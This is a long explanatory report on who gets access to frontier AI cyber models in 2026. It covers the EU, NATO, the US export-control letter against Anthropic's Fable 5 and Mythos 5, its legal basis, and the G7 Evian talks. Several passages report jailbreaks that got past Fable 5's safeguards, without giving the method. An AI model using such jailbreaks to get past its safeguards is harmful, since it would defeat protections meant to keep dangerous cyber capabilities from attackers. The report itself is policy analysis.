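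OpenAI started with the Five Eyes, a list of trusted countries that governments had drawn up long before for another purpose. The list leaves out the G7 members France, Germany, Italy and Japan. In its action plan, OpenAI promised to extend access to "trusted democratic allies and partners" over time, but did not define that phrase.

In May OpenAI offered the EU access to its cyber model. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the company's "transparency" and said access would help officials follow the model's deployment and address security concerns, according to Cyber Daily. In June, while Anthropic was still in difficulty with the US government, OpenAI listed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. Three G7 members, Italy, the United States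 and Britain, had no partnerships of their own on that list, though OpenAI had already briefed the United States and Britain.

### The EU's pursuit of Mythos

The Commission had much less success with Anthropic. When OpenAI made its offer in May, Regnier said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to its models. By then, American companies had had access to Mythos Preview for about a month.

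European banks faced a similar problem. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners. Any European bank that was not among the unnamed members could install the project's fixes but could not use Mythos to search its in-house software for flaws.

In early June, before the US order, the EU seemed about to gain access when Analytics Insight listed ENISA among the organisations reported to be joining Glasswing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) dates ENISA's access to three months after the first partners got the model, so the agency does not seem to have received Mythos 5 in the three days between its launch and the shutdown.

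The European Commission said that weekend that it was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against US partners and allies, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul la modelele* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, but the EU still had to wait. NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, and the subject was largely off the official agenda. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reported that the US government had alternated between export controls and wider access for allies through Glasswing, and that European governments were frustrated.

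On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, after "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), so it could compare the two companies' products.

Reports differ on how long the EU had negotiated for access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months in its headline but dates the discussions from June in its text. Five months is roughly the time since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The first meetings took place before June but did not cover access.

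The EU also received an older version. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, on 1 September, but reserved it for a small set of vetted organisations that did not include ENISA. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which BDM links to ENISA's access, sets duties for developers of the riskiest models but gives no agency a right to use them. Regnier's wording also suggests that the access was negotiated, so Anthropic could presumably end it.

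In October Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 5.1 through its three tiers, so ENISA and European companies can now apply for the newer model, though approval is not guaranteed. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of EU institutions, have also reviewed 27 software projects using several frontier models already available to ENISA. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them (Zorz, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, 2026). The review covered source code but did not test live applications (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, 2026). ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are out for all four.

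### NATO

OpenAI had wanted NATO as a customer since at least March, when it was considering supplying AI for the alliance's unclassified networks. According to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*, chief executive Sam Altman at first seemed to mean all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson said he had misspoken.

On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was working with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to its cyber models through Daybreak. NATO was already a heavy user, although headlines presented the access as new. It had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Earlier in November, participants in a NATO cyber exercise in Tallinn had used Daybreak to build and test AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps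 on their own.

National agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access too, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so OpenAI does not require its trusted partners to belong to formal alliances. The Polish agency, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. The agency's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes for anyone with the equipment, a shared benefit of the kind both companies had promised.

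### What did each company stand to gain?

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and paid for much of its partners' early use, but it also had something to gain. The June expansion followed a confidential filing to sell shares to the public and a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Calling a model too dangerous for general release also signals its capability to investors. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud businesses, so the project strengthened ties with companies that bring in customers. Anthropic later offered scans by Mythos 5 to subscribers to its enterprise plans.

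The security argument may still have been sincere. Thousands of severe vulnerabilities were a good reason for caution, whatever the company's financial plans.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to favour wide access, because every approved user might become a paying customer. Its 16 partners in the security industry, including IBM, Cisco and the accounting firm KPMG, can bring its models to clients around the world. OpenAI also benefited from Anthropic's dispute with the US government. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, and at least one other department, the State Department, moved its internal AI system from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's.

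Government work can be worth a lot of money. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, 300 billion tokens would cost between $7.5 million and $37.5 million, depending on the split between input and output. NATO may pay OpenAI much less. Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, said studying its usage would help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions", so OpenAI cannot count on keeping the work.

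### What can an excluded country do?

A country that neither company has chosen has few ways to object. Anthropic did not publicly name the countries in its June expansion, so a government outside the programme could not easily show that the company had treated it worse than its neighbours.

The selection criteria also favour some countries over others. A national power company in Portugal or New Zealand serves too few people to put 100 million at risk. Anthropic applied its estimate to most of the new members, not all, so smaller organisations were not ruled out. But prioritising by the largest possible damage will tend to put global suppliers first, many of them American, and leave software used in only one small country until later.

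Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could give foreign governments a say in who gets access. In October, however, applications to the new programme still went to Anthropic.

The EU could exert pressure because it has a large market and regulates the models sold there. OpenAI had made an offer, so an EU spokesman could also point out publicly that Anthropic had not. Even so, it took until September. A smaller country outside the Five Eyes and NATO has less to bargain with, and a rival supplier doesn't help if the US government restricts both companies at once.

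Since June, it has also become harder for governments to know whether to ask the company or the US government for access. The White House said in July that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, but Anthropic said in August that it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the US government. A government that is denied access may not find out whether Anthropic or the US government made the decision.

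## How did the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026?

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending Anthropic a letter, which the government did not publish. He reversed the decision in two more letters, on 26 and 30 June, and the models came back. It is still unclear whether he had the legal power to withdraw them. The export laws he used cover goods, software and technical information that reach a foreign person, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model.

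### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June and said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough for general release. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress, in a short test, towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour.

Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another report cited a person close to the company who told Reuters that the government had approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Several sources said officials had made it clear to Anthropic that they saw the launch as the first test of the executive order of 2 June (Fox Business,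 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials believed the method unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but Anthropic believed it gave users nothing they could not get from weaker models. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want them withdrawn.

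Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter followed late that afternoon, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

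Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice".

### Why Americans lost access too

The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as users abroad. Lutnick's letter required a licence for any destination in the world and for any "foreign person", wherever that person was. A German student in Boston therefore had to be cut off, and so, on the letter's wording, did an American using the model in Berlin. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off the user in Berlin but not the student in Boston.

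Anthropic had to comply at once. It had difficulty checking the nationality of its own account holders, and many requests also reached its models through other companies' software. A business may have built a model into a sales system or a coding tool that its foreign employees use, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic can see that such a request came from the business's account but may know nothing about the person who typed it.

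Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations that Anthropic had vetted, but large technology companies employ people from many countries. Anthropic's own foreign staff were also covered. Giving access to a single user of the wrong nationality could have broken the law.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. This is legally correct, because the letter did not prohibit Americans in the United States from using them. But officials had asked for a complete shutdown that afternoon, before sending the letter. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the company could not keep the model available. Lutnick replied, "That's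 the point." If the exchange is accurate, officials used the ban to get a shutdown that Anthropic had refused to carry out voluntarily.

### The security case and Anthropic's objection

In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had already obtained access to Mythos. The person did not name the group or explain how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls. Anthropic already prohibited people in China from using its products.

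Anthropic's ban did not remove the risk, because a foreign intelligence officer could open an account in another country under a false name. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop even such a user from using the dangerous capabilities. Officials who believed the safeguards had failed therefore had reason to worry about users everywhere, including in allied countries. This is probably the best argument for such a broad order, although it applies almost as well to a false account opened in the United States.

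Officials also criticized Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business, and another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix a problem.

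Anthropic argued on the day of the order that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted Congress to set up a transparent process, based on technical facts, for doing so.

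On 14 June, more than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Later tests also favoured Anthropic. The company found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. It also said that researchers at CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model as capable as Mythos. The Commerce Department has not published the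 evidence outsiders would need to judge.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and some people suspected that the government was punishing it. Sacks denied any connection. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and how to remove it. An administration official told Axios that the government had singled out one company for a technical reason, which was that no other model had passed the threshold set by Mythos.

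### How Lutnick lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex to the letter listed these organisations, which the Commerce Department had approved. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

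The approved organisations were American. So a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 again, even though the stated danger was foreign access, while the French government could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick cited as the basis for this decision. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

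Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so, gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and does nothing for the customers whose businesses had been disrupted. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, so foreign customers cannot tell what might count as a breach and end their access again. In August, a group of senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, that the department and the company had negotiated outside public view.

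### What did the licence requirement cover?

Lutnick's order of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for named items without publishing a general rule. Just Security noted that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters let the department act quickly and without warning the customer. It had never before used one to require a licence for every foreign person.

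The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's letter covered several kinds of transaction, which these regulations treat separately:

- An export sends an item from the United States to another country.
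- A reexport sends it on from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer passes it to a different user or use within a foreign country.
- A deemed export releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters. A deemed reexport does the same abroad, when the person who receives it is from a third country.

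A licence requirement does not formally ban any of these, because the company can apply and the government decides each case. But an application was unlikely to succeed, because BIS's rules set a presumption of denial for the kind of licence Lutnick demanded.

### The two legal authorities

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Act and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed of the legal analyses. Both sections let the department act by letter, but each has conditions that the order may not have met.

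Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Under the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the president must set up a process in which several agencies identify these technologies. The agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. They must also let the public comment. The commerce secretary then sets export controls on these technologies, if necessary through interim measures "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

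The section allows interim controls only for technology "identified pursuant to" the required process, though the government can argue that Congress allowed them so that officials could act before finishing that long process. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had followed the required steps for the two models and, if not, what entitled it to skip them.

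The secretary must also consider which countries already face US restrictions, and who is likely to use the technology and for what. An order that treated Canada and China alike is hard to reconcile with that duty. The Act also requires the secretary of state to propose any technology identified under section 4817 to the relevant multilateral regimes, in which countries agree on common lists of items to control. A control adopted that way would have given allies a say before it took effect.

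Section 744.22 is narrower. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will obtain or use the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS can act against these services "wherever located", which helps explain why the order also applied outside those countries.

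Mayer Brown accepted that the finding of a risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in an attack, but it found no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Section 744.22 is also a poor match for the reported weakness, because it does not deal with criminals, and a jailbreak of a public model would help criminal gangs at least as much as it would help Russian military intelligence.

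Both authorities also require an item that the law can control. Weights and source code qualify fairly easily. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled "technology". The Act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that other item. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.

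### Is using a model remotely an export?

A London bank that uses Fable 5 has only remote access to it. For more than a decade, BIS had told companies that remote services like this were not exports, and they had relied on that guidance in building their businesses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its first opinion in January 2009, to a company that asked about renting out computing power. The regulations did not cover the service because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by BSA (2023), a software industry association. According to the text of the opinion, the company had also asked whether it needed to find out its customers' nationality. Learn Export Compliance, a website for trade specialists, summarised the position as meaning that providers did not have to police what happened on their servers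 but were still responsible for what they knew. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in 2026, partly because nobody had required it to be able to.

In January 2011 BIS said that a cloud provider's foreign technicians could maintain its systems without a deemed-export licence, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, explained. But BIS also said that a provider might still need a licence to show a foreign employee controlled software or technology other than customers' own content. This limits how much the opinion helps Anthropic. The government's case is stronger for some of Anthropic's foreign staff, such as researchers who work directly with a model's weights, than for foreign customers who only send the model questions.

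The November 2014 opinion is the closest to the facts of June 2026. A company asked about a shop where customers use full-featured software in the cloud without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing at the time, BIS decided that giving someone access to controlled software in this way did not export it to them. Most people use Fable 5 in the same way, accessing the model in the cloud without downloading it.

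The three opinions do not settle the matter, because each answered one company's questions about the technology of its time, and BIS can change its position. But BIS would normally be expected to announce such a change, and all three opinions were still on its website at the end of June.

The government could also argue that the model's answers matter more than the model itself. If a user in another country gets working attack code from the model, dangerous code has crossed the border even though the weights have not. Mayer Brown suggested that the letter might apply only to output. But most of Fable 5's output is harmless, and a control on dangerous output would not need to cover a user who wants help with a spreadsheet.

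The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in Congress on 30 June, would give BIS power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Even if the bill passed, BIS would need to show that the model was a controlled item.

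The opinions and the bill suggest that the legal basis for cutting off ordinary foreign customers is weak. If the government is right about the law, it could require a licence for almost any American AI service that foreigners use, and other cloud companies could face the same treatment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had taken a different approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups, as Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* (2025) describes. The group the US government considered low-risk had 18 members, including the other six G7 countries, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the most restricted group. All other countries were in the middle group, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but also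 Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the EU.

The rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for certain destinations. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule also tightened controls on foreign use of American cloud computing, so the idea of regulating remote access predates Lutnick. It did not require a licence to ask a model a question.

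| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published rule, open to public comment | Private letter to one company |
| Models covered | Closed models above a training threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What needed a licence | Export of the weights | Any access by a foreign person |
| Treatment of G7 allies | In the low-risk group | Same as all other countries |
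| What became of it | The Trump administration did not enforce it | Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June |

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. The department also adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

Allied governments that suggested an exemption at Evian were therefore asking for a status similar to the one they had briefly held on paper. The rule would have eased their access to chips and weights without guaranteeing continued use of a company's best model, and the department could still have sent an is-informed letter. But an ally could look up which group it was in and try to move to another. In June 2026 there was no such list, and allied governments learned about the restrictions when Anthropic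 announced them.

The department could return to published rules without reviving the country groups. Mayer Brown suggested using 0Y521, a temporary category in the export control list for technologies that BIS has not yet classified. Developers would then at least know before launching a model which technical features concerned the government.

### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada. It sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws,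 and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Legion told the court that each day without the model "sidelines its engineers", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Anthropic was willing to fight the government in court over its supply-chain blacklisting, but in this dispute it was in daily talks that might restore the models within weeks, and a lawsuit could have disrupted those talks.

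Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted. American courts generally do not rule on a dispute that is over, although Legion could point out that Lutnick had kept the option to reimpose them. The case has no reported ruling.

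## What did the G7 discuss and agree at Evian?

At the summit that ended on 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders discussed who may use American frontier models but "did not agree on a joint declaration", according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. They did sign a statement asking finance officials and cyber experts to study frontier AI. Unnamed diplomats said the request for a "trusted partners" exemption from the US ban came up in private conversations, mainly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By early December the G7 had published no scheme for trusted partners.

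### The request to Lutnick

The summit opened with a dinner on 15 June, three days after Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), a Reuters report from the next day, cited three diplomatic sources. One said that several delegates had discussed giving trusted partners access to cutting-edge US models with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies. The third confirmed that nobody expected a statement on it on Wednesday, when technology was on the agenda. The Financial Times had reported the idea first.

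As the diplomats described it, a limited number of partners would get access to models from companies like Anthropic, despite the ban on foreign nationals. Lutnick was the obvious person to ask because he could have made an exception without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

The evidence for the request is fairly thin. Reuters' headline refers to G7 leaders, but the only conversation for which its sources gave a setting was between delegates and US officials on the sidelines of a dinner. None of its three sources described Lutnick's reply, and the report quotes no American official. Diplomatic sources told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that the conversations were "delicate and evolving". Nobody has published a written proposal, so the request is more safely described as an idea that allies floated than as an offer that Washington accepted or refused.

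Some leaders publicly asked for access. On 17 June President Macron urged the United States to share its most advanced AI, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for close coordination with the American government and that the technology's potential should be available to all countries. This went further than the diplomats' idea, which would have helped only a few countries.

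### What did the idea leave open?

Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, summed up the debate as a fight over who can use the models, under what conditions, and whether governments can switch them off. The diplomats' accounts don't cover any of these questions, or who would make the decisions.

An exemption for whole countries would have been hard to apply to a public model. If Lutnick had exempted Canadians, Anthropic would still have had to distinguish Canadian users from Chinese ones, and it might have kept Fable 5 offline anyway. A list of exempt companies is easier to apply because a developer knows its business customers, but it does nothing for ordinary users and little for small firms.

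Choosing which countries to include was also difficult. The leaders of South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Ukraine also attended the summit, but no diplomat said whether the scheme would be open to their countries. The EU takes part in the G7 as a bloc. If it counted as one partner, 24 member states outside the G7 would have gained access through it. Otherwise, members such as Poland and the Netherlands would have had to apply individually.

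The diplomats did not mention any conditions for access. Washington could have copied the vetting and monitoring in the companies' own programmes. It could also have asked for political commitments, such as tighter limits on trade with China. A government might accept vetting and monitoring but refuse the political commitments.

The Commerce Department would have decided whether to grant any exemption. There is no report that the allies asked for a joint committee or a right of appeal.

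Even the American "trusted partners" that Lutnick let back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June had no guarantee of keeping their access. A foreign government with the same terms could use the model to check its software but could not count on still having it a month later. For a bank or a power company that builds its defences around a model, guaranteed notice before losing access might matter more than a place on the list of trusted partners.

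### What did the leaders sign?

*The G7 Evian Summit's Significant Performance So Far* (Kirton, 2026) reports that by the start of the summit's third day, the leaders had issued six statements containing 112 commitments, all of which President Trump had accepted. The leaders had yet to address technology. Press Club (2026) lists statements on international partnerships, an Ebola outbreak and cancer. The first of these, *G7 Leaders' Statement on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), deals with development and investment finance.

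Frontier AI appears in a text about the economy, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported it as well. In one paragraph, the leaders made three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and consider what it means for productivity and jobs. They should work with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
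- The G7 cyber expert group should "as appropriate" share more information and identify best practices, in light of recent developments in frontier models.
- Cybersecurity agencies and other bodies in existing G7 groups should talk to each other more.

The statement does not mention access to models, trusted partners or the US ban. The cyber expert group is made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors, so its work would reach banks before hospitals or power companies. Sharing information can help even if no one shares a model. If an American bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a widely used program, a supervisor in Rome can pass on the warning.

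Two other passages could be useful in an argument about access, although they are about other subjects. In one, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". A European diplomat could quote this against an order that had barred every foreign national five days earlier. But that passage is about energy, fertiliser and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Washington would answer that a restriction based on national security is not arbitrary.

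The leaders also promised to look for weak points in strategic sectors, including critical technologies. They wanted to reduce "excessive dependencies" and address "the risk of technology leakage". That sentence could appeal both to Europeans, who depend on American AI, and to the Americans, who were worried about leaks. The surrounding paragraph is about "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that usually refers to China in G7 texts.

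Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes another Evian commitment, without naming the statement it comes from, to share data as well as "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. The commitment could give a government test results that help it decide whether to allow a model, but the quoted wording does not promise use of the model. Another statement, on children's safety online, asked for digital platforms that are "safe by design".

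The leaders promised to coordinate on the effects of frontier AI while their officials were still discussing who could have access to it. On the summit's last day, iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported the coordination as a pledge and the trusted-partner scheme as under discussion. In mid-July, Bitter still called the scheme a "reported" initiative.

### The working lunch

On 17 June the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Trump brought Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The guests included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alexandr Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI and Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

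Participants largely avoided discussing the ban. Mensch said they had not addressed it "head-on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). It came up indirectly when Mensch argued that countries should keep their supply chains interdependent to make the world economy more stable. Trump said afterwards that talks with Anthropic were "going fine". Some Europeans sympathised with Trump. Uljan Sharka, of the European AI company Domyn, said Anthropic had forced the administration to act by advertising how well its models found software flaws.

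Four ideas for cooperation were circulating by the end of the lunch, and later accounts sometimes merge them. Bitter, for example, says the lunch produced a US-led coalition that would work through a trusted-partner programme. Delegates had raised the exemption with Lutnick two days before the lunch.

| Idea | Who put it forward | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners | Delegates from G7 members | To let approved countries or companies use models despite the US ban |
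| US-led coalition | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | To agree on rules for AI and protect against its risks |
| International forum | Sam Altman of OpenAI | To set standards for testing and analyse models' risks |
| Platform of democracies | President Macron | To define standards, including for cybersecurity |

**Von der Leyen's case for sharing.** Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing access would benefit Americans too. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, so it was in their "mutual interest" that European citizens and companies could safely use the best models. If attackers break into a large European bank, American banks that trade with it may also suffer, and no European bank had Mythos at the time, Rose and colleagues reported. She also offered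 Europe as a leading market for industrial AI.

Von der Leyen praised US efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, and the Commission did not make a fuss about the ban. This was probably sensible, since Lutnick could lift the ban on his own and had little reason to do so for a critic. But the argument only gives Washington a reason to let European banks and security agencies use a model, not to give up the power to stop them.

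Amodei and Hassabis both called for international cooperation led by the United States, two people with knowledge of the meeting told CNBC (Nicol-Schwarz, 2026). One of them said Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, on trading chips and critical components without China, and on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. The CNBC article does not define structured access, but Anthropic already practised a version of it by giving each group of users as much of a model's ability as the company judged safe.

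Amodei's list paired model access with chip measures, which Quartz (2026) described as coordinated limits on exports to China. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, so these allies could help keep it from China and expect access to models in return. Amodei's company also stood to benefit, because an agreed system for foreign access would have made another sudden ban on its products less likely.

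The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two people familiar with the discussions. Carney's office did not respond to CNBC. He is reported only to have accepted American leadership, and there is no sign that Canada committed to terms or was promised access, although the headline of *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) also includes "Canada said yes". The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to the article.

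Altman, the first executive to speak, wanted an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. He said AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU, an American radio station. Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). G20 leaders created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It coordinates national regulators but cannot bind them, so a similar body for AI could not order the US government to allow access to a model abroad.

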